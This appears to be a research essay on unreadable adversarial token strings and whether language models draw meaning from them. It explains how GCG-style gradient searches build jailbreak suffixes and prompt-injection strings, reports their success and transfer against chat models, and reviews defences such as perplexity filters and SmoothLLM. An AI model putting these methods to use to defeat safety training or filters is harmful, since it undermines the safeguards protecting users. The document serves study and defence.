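# Unreadable token strings in attacks on language models, and whether they carry usable meaning

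## Unreadable prompts and what counts as meaning

Language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, sometimes respond reliably to text that people cannot read. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used an automated search to rewrite the sentence "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" into a string containing "priceungeureau", "weekestig" and "%}20% durch", with scraps of computer code in between. Models could usually answer a plain English question about the garbled version of a short, made-up fact like this one.

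An unnatural string is a sequence of tokens that people cannot read as language but that reliably changes what a model writes. Most of the strings that researchers study come from search algorithms, so they are often called "optimized prompts" (a prompt is the text someone gives a model to respond to). Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that they consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rare in the training data. The best-known kind is the jailbreak suffix, which attackers add after a request to make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse.

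It is well established that such strings work as attacks. Whether a model gets any content from them is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as content.

### How a model takes in a string

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), explains that these predictions also yield a score for a whole passage, which is the probability of the first word multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. By this measure, "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" is far more probable than the same words in a jumbled order. A model generates text by picking a next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again.

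Language models read text as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a symbol, and any token can follow any other, so a search that picks tokens freely can produce strings that no person would type. Token boundaries also need not fall where a reader expects them. A person sees "priceungeureau" as one nonsense word, but a model may well receive the ordinary token "price" followed by leftover fragments.

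Developers first train a chat model to predict a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. This later work includes safety training, which teaches the model to turn down certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional goal at OpenAI as a refusal boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the user's intent. The paper considers this boundary brittle when a prompt obscures that intent. According to OpenAI's web page on the same work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the approach introduced with GPT-5 instead aims for the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. Much of the research on unnatural strings used chat models from 2023 and 2024,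 before that change. Developers don't set out to teach a model what an unnatural string means at any of these stages, so its success on one needs explaining.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the usual definition, which for a string of n tokens comes to:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ] )

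Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose "prices rose sharply" is three tokens long and a model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 (invented numbers). The logarithms are −2.303, −1.609 and −0.916, which add up to −4.828 and average −1.609. Changing the sign of the average and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 5, so the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. For "sharply prices rose" the probabilities might be 0.001, 0.0004 and 0.02, which give a perplexity of 500.

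High perplexity means that a model assigns a string low probability, which doesn't show whether the string works as a prompt. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) compared three kinds of prompt on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. Average perplexity was given as 11.73 for machine-made prompts, 11.56 for random tokens and 4.10 for natural prompts. These figures appear to be logarithms, since the paper's formula for a closely related measure is one, and the ordinary perplexities would then be roughly 124,000, 105,000 and 60. On either reading, the machine-made prompts were on average as improbable as random tokens, yet many of them made the model write a sentence that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

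### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who reports that a model "understands" gibberish could mean any of these:

1. Control: the string makes the model produce a particular output.
2. Equivalence: the string has the same effect as some readable prompt.
3. Recovery: the model can restate what the string conveys, or answer new questions from it.
4. Correspondence: changing one part of the string changes the output in a matching way.

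Control over a model's output is the easiest standard of meaning for an unreadable string to meet. A password opens an account without describing anything inside it, and a string of tokens could work on a model in a similar way. Getting the intended output doesn't show whether the string holds something like a description of that output or just pushes the model into a state that happens to produce it.

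Even if a gibberish string produces the same answer as an English instruction, it may not carry that instruction's meaning.

There is reason for caution about treating unreadable prompts as meaningful. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that machine-generated and human-written prompts produced different patterns of activity inside a model even when the outputs were similar. They suggest, on evidence they call preliminary, that only natural prompts engage a properly linguistic part of the network.

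The other reason is that the readable prompt may not have worked through its meaning either. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. They placed the sentence pairs in more than 30 handwritten templates. Some templates described the task properly, some described a different task, and some were irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long. Given some worked examples, models learned the task as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones, including GPT-3, the largest model they tried. However, every model did better with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading instruction. These models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about how a current assistant treats an instruction. Still,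 when an unreadable string matches the effect of a readable prompt, that is evidence that the string carries meaning only to the extent that the readable prompt worked through its own meaning.

A string that works only as a password cannot meet the standard of recovery. If a model has taken in the GoldMine sentence, it should be able to name the company or the percentage when asked. Answers to new questions are better evidence than restatement, because Duan and colleagues' search rewarded strings from which models could reproduce the original sentence, so a restatement is partly evidence of control.

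Correspondence is an even stricter requirement. Replacing 20% with 30% in the garbled string should change the model's answer to 30% and leave the company the same. Sensitivity to changes is not enough. When Cherepanova and Zou removed or replaced a single token, more than 70% of their working prompts failed, but those failures don't show what the original token stood for.

Only recovery and correspondence count here as usable meaning. This working definition concerns what a model can do with a string and leaves open whether models understand anything, including plain English. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) sets out three theories of meaning (formal, grounded and distributional) and cautions against assuming that models capture meaning as people do. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that training on strings does not confine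 a model to representing strings, any more than learning language from sound confines people to representing sound. None of the tests described below requires taking a side in that dispute.

The definition also does not depend on whether people can read the string. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) measures readability for people and usability for models separately, by asking both groups questions about the same compressed texts. People answered less accurately from the compressed versions, but models still seemed able to use them.

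### What a fair test has to rule out

A model can give the right answer after reading an unnatural string for reasons that have little to do with the string. The simplest check is to try random tokens. If a random string of the same length works as well, the search found nothing special. Cherepanova and Zou observed that chat models typically reply to random tokens by saying that the question makes no sense, so a string that gets a specific and correct reply passes this check, though the check is a weak one.

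Another useful comparison is to give the model no text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave models step-by-step working for competition mathematics problems, altered in various ways. With the working removed entirely, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the problems when allowed to think before answering, and none when it had to answer immediately. Without that comparison, a researcher could credit the supplied text with answers that the model had worked out for itself. The same concern applies to fine-tuning, where a model may learn from the answers regardless of what replaces the instructions. Duan and colleagues therefore also trained models on random and on empty instructions.

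Shuffled words provide a different test because they keep a text's vocabulary but destroy its order. The results of Chen and colleagues show why random tokens cannot replace shuffled words in this test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, when the models had to answer immediately.

| Working supplied to the model | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
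|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Shuffling the words shows that two of the three models hardly needed the argument's order. A researcher who compared the intact text only with random words would miss this and might attribute the gap of some 80 points to the models following an argument. A test of word order has to shuffle whole words, because mixing word fragments, as in the row for shuffled tokens, also destroys the words themselves.

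It is less clear how far this tolerance extends. The working often contains the final answer, and hiding just that answer lowered GPT-OSS's score from 91.3% to 73.3%. On programming problems, shuffling the words lowered OLMo's score from 56% to below 1%. Finding a number among shuffled words is evidently much easier than reconstructing a program from them.

The most stringent check for strings like the GoldMine one is to test the keywords alone, since Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their method inevitably leaves words of the original in place. For example, a reader might see only the keywords of "Ana lent Ben 20 dollars on Monday" in alphabetical order (20, Ana, Ben, dollars, lent, Monday) and be asked how much money changed hands, on what day, and who owes whom. The list gives the amount and the day, and a guess at who owes whom will be right half the time. The reader would therefore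 score 2.5 out of 3 on average, or 83%.

Background knowledge can make the loss of word order even harder to detect. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) uses "The earth revolves around the sun" and "The sun revolves around the earth", which contain the same words, to illustrate a scrambling from which models cannot reliably recover the intended meaning. A model that has only the words will presumably favour the true version, so if every sentence in a test is true, the model will appear to have recovered the meaning.

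Kang, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with set phrases. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, they scrambled 3,543 four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and asked twelve models to restore and explain them. The models often explained an expression correctly but failed to put its characters back in order. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, none restored more than about 31% of the expressions. A model can recognize a familiar phrase from only a few of its parts, so a correct explanation is weak evidence that it has worked out how the parts fit together.

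Duan and colleagues used a version of each check. Their shuffled baseline, which includes a few added special characters, is also the starting point of their search, so comparing it with the search's result measures what the search added. For the keyword baseline, they kept only the words that most influenced the model. If an unnatural string does no better than its keywords alone, the comparison gives no reason to think that the rest of the string carries meaning.

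The choice of question matters as much as the choice of baseline. In the garbled GoldMine string, a patient person can still pick out "stock", "price", "last", "Inc.", "20%" and the company's name, but the word "increased" is gone. Asking how far the price moved tests very little because "20%" is still readable. Asking whether the price rose or fell tests more, as long as the set also includes companies whose shares fell. Otherwise, a model that always answers "rose" would get every question right.

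## How automated search produces unreadable prompts

Most unnatural strings come from a search that starts with arbitrary text, swaps one token at a time and keeps the swaps that make a chosen output more likely. The technique began in 2017 as a way to fool programs that sort news articles by topic. Researchers published new versions in 2019 and 2020, and in 2023 they used the same idea in Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to attack the safety training of chat models. None of these methods is designed to produce gibberish, and the 2017 version included an attempt to avoid it.

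### Why text is harder to search than images

Researchers could fool image classifiers years before they could reliably fool chat models. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes attacks on images as straightforward and attributes the delay for text to its being discrete. The brightness of a pixel is a number, so an attacker can raise it from 0.50 to 0.51, see that the classifier has become slightly less confident, and keep going in the same direction. Tokens have no values in between, so an attacker can't move a word in a prompt slightly from "cat" toward "dog" and check the effect.

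A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on continuous quantities. Someone with a copy of the model could adjust the embeddings directly, much as they would adjust an image's pixels. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found this relatively easy. But an adjusted embedding usually matches no token, so it can't be entered into public chat services, which accept only text.

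Trying every string is also infeasible. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and even testing every one-token change to one such string would take about 640,000 runs of the model. All four methods therefore use the continuous arithmetic inside the model to guess which swaps are worth making.

### The arithmetic of one swap

Call the prompt x and the tokens of the target text y₁ to y_H. The search scores a prompt by its loss, which is high when the target is improbable:

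L(x) = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁) ]

The formula resembles the one for perplexity, but it adds up the logarithms without averaging them, and it includes only the probability of the target, not that of the prompt. A loss of 0 would mean that the model was certain to write the target.

To see how a swap would affect the loss, researchers represent the token at one position as a one-hot vector, a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model multiplies this list by a table of numbers to get the embedding. The same calculation works for entries such as 0.99 and 0.01, although they correspond to no real token, so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry. The slope for token b, written g_b, is the rate at which the loss would change if b's entry rose slightly. Together,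 the slopes make up the gradient. A single backward pass through the model, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs, gives the slopes for every token at every position.

Swapping token a for token b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed the same all the way, the change in loss would be:

L(after) − L(before) ≈ g_b − g_a

This is a first-order estimate. It extends the slope at the starting point over the whole distance to another token, so it can be badly wrong. The later methods use it only to draw up a shortlist, then run the model on candidates from the shortlist, calculate the true loss for each and keep the candidate with the lowest.

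An imaginary model has a vocabulary of only five words, "cats", "sleep", "moon", "blue" and "seven". The target is "cats sleep", and the current prompt is "blue blue". After this prompt the model gives "cats" a probability of 0.1, and after "cats" it gives "sleep" a probability of 0.2. The target therefore has a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 3.91. The table shows invented figures for replacing the second "blue".

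| Second word | Slope | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue (now) | 0.3 | – | 3.91 |
| moon | −1.6 | 2.01 | 4.20 |
| seven | −1.2 | 2.41 | 1.61 |
| cats | −0.9 | 2.71 | 2.81 |
| sleep | −0.4 | 3.21 | not checked |

For "seven", the estimated change is −1.2 − 0.3 = −1.5, which would lower the loss from 3.91 to 2.41. A search limited to three checks runs the model on "blue moon", "blue seven" and "blue cats", which give the target probabilities of 0.015, 0.20 and 0.06 respectively. "Moon" had the best estimate, but it makes the target less likely than before. The search keeps "seven" and starts its next round from "blue seven", a phrase unrelated to sleeping cats.

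### HotFlip and the problem of keeping text readable

The gradient estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to make a classifier mislabel a text by changing as few characters as possible. The classifier, trained on 120,000 news articles, read each article one character at a time and labelled it as world news, sport, business, or science and technology. Any wrong label counted as a success, so HotFlip looked for changes that raised the loss on the correct label.

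Changing a single letter could be enough to change the classifier's answer. In a sentence about the mood in Soweto, a township in South Africa, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. HotFlip chose its changes using the estimate, so in the example above it would have picked "moon". To combine several changes, it used a beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial solutions instead of only one. When it could change up to 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only the mistakes the classifier made with high confidence.

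People could still read the altered articles. The median accuracy of human labellers fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed the meaning to survive because a changed label is only a mistake if the text still means the same thing. Whole-word attacks were much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the label, so the researchers allowed only close substitutes that were the same part of speech. Under those rules they found just 41 successful attacks on a film-review classifier, about 2% of the sentences it had labelled correctly.

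Training the news classifier on altered articles lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%. Developers still use this method, called adversarial training, so a low success rate on a recent model may partly reflect training against the same kind of attack.

### Triggers that work on any input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoided having to preserve the original text's meaning by leaving the text unchanged and placing a short string, called a trigger, in front of it. The trigger did not have to make sense, but it had to cause the same mistake on any input. Their search started from a repeated word such as "the" and minimised the average loss over batches of examples. Unlike HotFlip, it also checked the true loss of shortlisted tokens.

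A film review classifier labelled 86.2% of positive reviews correctly, but only 29.1% when the words "zoning tapping fiennes" were added to the start of each review. The researchers had banned obvious sentiment words, so the search could not simply add obviously negative ones.

Wallace and colleagues could explain the result for one group of models, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Putting the word "nobody" at the start of the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy on sentences that did follow from 89.5% to 0.03%. In the training data, "nobody" had an unusually strong association with contradictions. The researchers then skipped the search and chose words by that association alone. The word "no" reduced another model's accuracy to about 2%. The trigger worked because the models had learned to rely on this association, and "nobody"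 still had something like its ordinary negative force.

The triggers for question answering are harder to interpret. The models answered questions by copying a phrase from a paragraph. The researchers put "new york" into the paragraph and searched for words to surround it, and one model then gave "new york" as its answer to 46.7% of questions beginning with "where". When they changed "new york" to "los angeles" and kept the other words, the model answered "los angeles" 49.2% of the time. The surrounding words made the model more likely to choose the phrase between them, whatever it was. Changing part of the string changed the output to match, which appears to meet the standard of correspondence, but the changed part was plain English that the model only had to copy.

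Word associations explained little of this effect, since strings built from words that often appear next to answers did only slightly better than the target answer alone. Shuffling the surrounding words usually weakened the trigger, though some new orders worked nearly as well as the original.

The test most like a modern jailbreak targeted GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had recently released. A nonsensical six-token trigger made the smallest version write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked 58% of the time on a version about three times as large, which the search had not used. Wallace and colleagues suggested that future work look for grammatical triggers, which would be easier to interpret and harder to notice.

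### AutoPrompt and the search for better questions

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the search for a harmless purpose, to find out what facts and skills two models, BERT and RoBERTa, had picked up in training. Both models fill in missing words, so a researcher can test them with a sentence such as "Obama was born in" followed by a blank. Because a wrong answer may only mean that the wording was poor, the researchers used the search to choose the wording.

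At each step, AutoPrompt works on one token of the prompt. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on each and keeps the one that makes the correct answers most probable. For classifying film reviews, the prompt was the same few tokens, placed between each review and a blank for the model to fill in. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with its best prompt, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", and 85.2% with the handwritten prompt "this movie was". BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% with the handwritten prompt to 82.3% with AutoPrompt's. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT's first answer was correct 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts, 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones.

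An unreadable prompt can therefore work better than a sensible one, at least on these small models. This is a stronger result than equivalence, but it doesn't show recovery, because nobody asked the models what "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" conveyed. The prompt was the same for every review, so it could not contain the answer to any particular one. For the factual questions, Shin and colleagues also prevented the search from using proper nouns or any answer from the training examples. Without that rule, the search could have raised its score by adding common answers to the prompt.

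The prompts contained some relevant words. For questions about the position an athlete plays, the search produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". The string is ungrammatical, but most of its words are about sport, and they may well be enough for BERT to predict the right sort of answer for the blank. The handwritten prompt, "plays in … position", was less specific about what sort of answer was needed. Shin and colleagues nevertheless listed the lack of interpretability as a drawback of their method.

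In another test, BERT had to extract a fact from a given sentence. With machine-made prompts, its precision was 90.7%, but this fell to 56.4% when the researchers replaced the true facts in the sentences with false ones. Many of BERT's earlier answers had evidently come from its training rather than from the sentences.

### How GCG defeated safety training

In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported that existing text attacks had little success in making safety-trained chat models write harmful text. The models might have been robust, or the attacks might have been too weak. To find out which, the paper proposed finding some working prompts by brute force, then checking whether an attack searching the same set of prompts could find one. GCG, an attack published a month later, showed that the earlier attacks had been too weak for at least two popular open models.

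GCG adds a suffix to a request and searches for suffix tokens that make the model start its reply by agreeing. For a harmless request, the target might be "Sure, here is a recipe for bread". Zou and colleagues specified only this opening and relied on the model's tendency to continue once it has begun to comply. The target repeats the request because a search for "Sure" alone might find a suffix that changes the subject and makes the model agree to do something else.

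A successful jailbreak is limited evidence that the suffix carries meaning. The request stays in plain English, and the model can take everything specific in its answer from there, so a long and detailed answer is no evidence that the suffix had any content of its own. The suffix has to convey "comply" at most, and it may convey nothing and simply make refusal less likely.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in which candidates it checks. AutoPrompt chooses one position before it checks any candidates, while GCG draws candidates from the shortlists for all positions. In the example with the cats, suppose the best replacement for the first word would lower the loss only to 3.2. If AutoPrompt had chosen the first word for that round, it could do no better. GCG would check some replacements for each word, so it might find "blue seven", which has a loss of 1.61.

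Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, two open chat models from 2023, using the same number of checks per step for each method. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exact harmful sentence | Vicuna | 25 | 88 |
| | Llama 2 | 3 | 57 |
| Comply with one request | Vicuna | 95 | 99 |
| | Llama 2 | 45 | 56 |
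| Comply with new requests, using one shared suffix | Vicuna | 98 | 98 |
| | Llama 2 | 35 | 84 |

AutoPrompt already overcame Vicuna's refusals, so GCG does better on that model only when the output has to match a sentence exactly. On Llama 2, GCG does much better than AutoPrompt both at producing exact sentences and when a single suffix is shared across requests. The researchers developed the shared suffix on 25 requests and then tested it on 100 others.

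The gradient may matter less to GCG than the method's name suggests. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens and kept the rest of GCG unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time with random suggestions and about 25% with gradient-based ones. The test covered only part of one benchmark and used prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Still, it suggests that checking candidates on the real model can account for most of GCG's success, and that usable strings are common enough for a random search to find them.

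### What happened when the suffixes met other models

GCG needs a copy of the model to calculate gradients, so Zou and colleagues could not run it on commercial services. They searched on open models and then tried the resulting suffixes on commercial ones. The table shows the percentage of 388 harmful requests that succeeded on the commercial models in 2023.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
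|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With one suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With at least one of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The figures in the last row are the best known, but a request counts as a success there if any of the suffixes worked. PaLM 2 also had eight attempts at each answer, which makes its column look worse than the others.

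Transfer on this scale counts against the idea that a suffix exploits a quirk of one model. Zou and colleagues suggested that it occurs partly because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Research on images had already shown that attacks transfer easily between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. This would explain the high rate on GPT-3.5, but less obviously the rates on PaLM 2 or the first Claude.

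These results are now out of date. Hofer and colleagues ran the most direct later test, which used prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They surrounded a plain English instruction with GCG tokens found on Qwen3-4B, selected cases where the attack had worked on that model, and tried them on other models. Strings made to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B. The rate was 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models date from 2025, so the experiment does not cover models released in 2026.

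When a string that Qwen can use fails against GPT-5, the failure is poor evidence that the string means nothing to GPT-5. In the same experiment, readable attacks mostly failed on GPT-5 too. Hofer and colleagues used one copy of GPT-5 to write persuasive injections in ordinary English against another copy and to revise them according to the target's responses. These succeeded less than 5% of the time, even though GPT-5 can certainly read English. A model that has learned not to obey instructions in an email will ignore them whether or not it can understand them.

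Results on open models have also become less impressive. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that success fell as models got larger, and that many apparent successes disappeared when GPT-4o judged the whole answer instead of a program checking how it began. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that GCG did about as well as no attack on Gemma and Llama 3.1. The paper suggests that developers have probably trained newer models to resist well-known attacks like this one, but warns that its own version of GCG stops early and may be weaker than others. Published success rates for the same old model, Llama 2 7B, range from 23.7% to 88%, so a single figure is weak evidence about either the method or the model.

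Researchers still use GCG to stress-test defences. For example, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) measures how well classifiers resist short suffixes.

### Why the result is gibberish

The loss measures only how a prompt changes the target's probability, so GCG chooses "blue moon" over "blue seven" only if it makes the target more likely. Readable text is also a tiny fraction of what the search can choose from. If 100 of the 32,000 tokens could acceptably continue a readable sentence at each point, 10⁴⁰ of the 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings would be readable, or one in 10⁵⁰. A search that doesn't select for readability will almost never end on a readable string by chance.

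The way GCG searches makes a readable prompt even less likely. It fills a fixed number of positions and changes one token at a time. If seven of the twenty tokens were enough for a clear instruction, the other thirteen positions would still have to contain something, because the search cannot delete them. Going from one sensible sentence to another usually means changing several words at once, so a search that changes one token at a time has to pass through nonsense on the way. It is not rewarded for returning to readable text.

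Gibberish can also score better than readable text. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) gives a harmless example from a children's story that continues "help him. Suddenly, he heard a voice". The story's preceding words, which end "hoped someone would", gave this continuation a loss of 11.55. GCG replaced them with a string beginning "Boboach att ag ChS asked cake.vel near", and the loss fell to 10.11. In a second example, the loss fell from 17.22 to 12.99. A story is written to make sense to a reader, so its text may not be what makes the next line most predictable to a model.

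Prompts found by automated search look strange partly because they contain fragments of words, but they can be unreadable even when every token is a whole word. Melamed and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories using whole words as tokens, then searched for a prompt with the same effect as "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed". The result began "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes Pete visor". They suggest that rare tokens turn up so often in such prompts because models were trained on too few examples of them, which may give these tokens an unusually strong influence on the search.

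Even so, some strings contain readable text, although the search doesn't require it. Zou and colleagues describe a suffix containing a nearly grammatical English instruction that roughly matched the search's target. They had the impression that strings showed more of this structure when the search had to satisfy several requests and models at once. If so, one possible reason is that models share ordinary language but not their individual quirks. The observation is anecdotal, though, and they point out that other suffixes had much less structure.

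Researchers can get readable attacks by designing the search to produce them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that fooled classifiers and looked natural to people. *AutoDAN* (2023) combined the jailbreak objective with one for readability and chose its tokens from left to right. Its prompts kept a high success rate and also got past filters that block text with high perplexity. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, injections in plain English succeeded on Qwen3-4B 44.6% of the time, compared with 23.0% for GCG strings that the researchers had tailored to the same tasks. Unreadable strings appear in so many attacks because the search objectives left out readability, so their frequency is weak evidence about whether a model can find content in them.

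## Why the strings were first treated as by-products of training

By 2024 there were several reasons to suspect that unnatural strings exploit accidents of training and convey nothing to the model. This by-product view makes two claims, and the first can be true without the second. For example, the trigger word "nobody" exploited an accident of training but still had meaning.

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who wanted to block attacks or measure how far they spread. They called the strings gibberish or nonsensical but did not set out to test whether a model could get any content from them.

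### Improbable text is easy to filter

GCG suffixes are so improbable that a simple filter catches nearly all of them. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested a filter that blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so all of those requests passed by design. A second version checked each stretch of ten tokens, because a short run of gibberish can go undetected in a long readable prompt. On five small open chat models from 2023, at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes passed the first filter and none passed the second.

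The researchers also tried adding low perplexity to the goals of GCG's search, but it could not achieve both low perplexity and a successful attack. As they gave low perplexity more weight, the success rate soon fell below that of the same requests with no suffix. AutoDAN's readable prompts show that this was a limitation of the search, not evidence that a suffix has to be gibberish to work.

The filters also blocked harmless text, flagging about 6% of ordinary instructions when checking whole prompts and 9% when checking stretches of ten tokens. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter on Gemini 1.5 worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish and poorly against one that produces readable text. It warns that code, web addresses and mathematics could set off false alarms because their perplexity is naturally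 high. Automated attacks also don't always raise perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack on the Qwen2.5 models raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples.

The false alarms show why a filter's success is poor evidence about meaning. A model can follow a line of code it would not have predicted, and a surprising text may even contain more information than a predictable one.

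### Small edits break the suffixes

Language models, like people, can read a sentence with several typing errors, but GCG suffixes are much more sensitive to changed characters. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) started with suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, then altered characters at random. It reports that altering 10% of the characters, or about ten in a suffix of average length, reduced success to below 1%. The paper's text and a figure caption differ on which kinds of edit had this effect.

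SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defence. It makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Suppose each altered copy has a probability α of not producing a harmful answer. With N copies, the defence then works with probability:

P = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

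C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If editing one copy stops an attack 80% of the time, using ten edited copies stops it 99.4% of the time. The defence can therefore be very effective even if many altered suffixes still work.

Other results in the same paper suggest that many did. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both produce a harmful answer. On Vicuna this still happened 13.9% of the time when SmoothLLM replaced 10% of the characters. The attack must have worked on a single altered copy at least 13.9% of the time, and possibly as much as 37% (the square root of 13.9%), which is hard to reconcile with a figure below 1%. Some of those successes may be scoring errors. Robey and colleagues note that several common judges count a reply as a jailbreak when the model only replies that the question makes no sense.

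Character edits also make readable text harder for models to process, though the effect is smaller. On a two-choice test of physical common sense, replacing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost between a fifth and a quarter of their advantage over guessing. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) warns that character edits can damage ordinary queries so badly that a model no longer understands them.

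*Baseline Defenses* also tested moving only the boundaries between tokens, leaving every character in place, for example by splitting "studying" into "study" and "ing". The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not fall on a third model, Falcon. The quality of Vicuna's and Guanaco's answers to ordinary instructions declined much less. At least on those two models, the suffixes depended on their exact tokens much more than readable text did.

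Passwords behave this way, but so do web addresses, which fail after one wrong character even though each identifies a particular page. Ordinary language survives errors because it is redundant. GCG scores only the exact string it is testing, so its search doesn't reward redundancy. As with Cherepanova and Zou's edits, sensitivity to changes doesn't by itself show correspondence.

Paraphrasing comes closer to testing whether a model can recover meaning from the strings. *Baseline Defenses* used ChatGPT to reword the attacked prompts, and it usually restated the request and ignored the suffix. The attack's success on Vicuna then fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. ChatGPT apparently found nothing in the suffixes to restate. However, the search that produced them had used Vicuna and Guanaco, so the result is weak evidence of what those two models could get from the strings. A suffix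 that conveys no more than "comply" would also leave a paraphraser little to restate.

### Triggers often fail on other models

If a string exploits one model's quirks, it should fail on others. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated Zou and colleagues' search with the same combinations of source models and tested the resulting triggers on 13 open models. They used a separate model to judge the answers and measured how much each trigger raised the share of harmful ones. The average rise was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B. Some triggers did transfer to Guanaco and MPT. Triggers found on the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat did not work on the 13B version, or vice versa.

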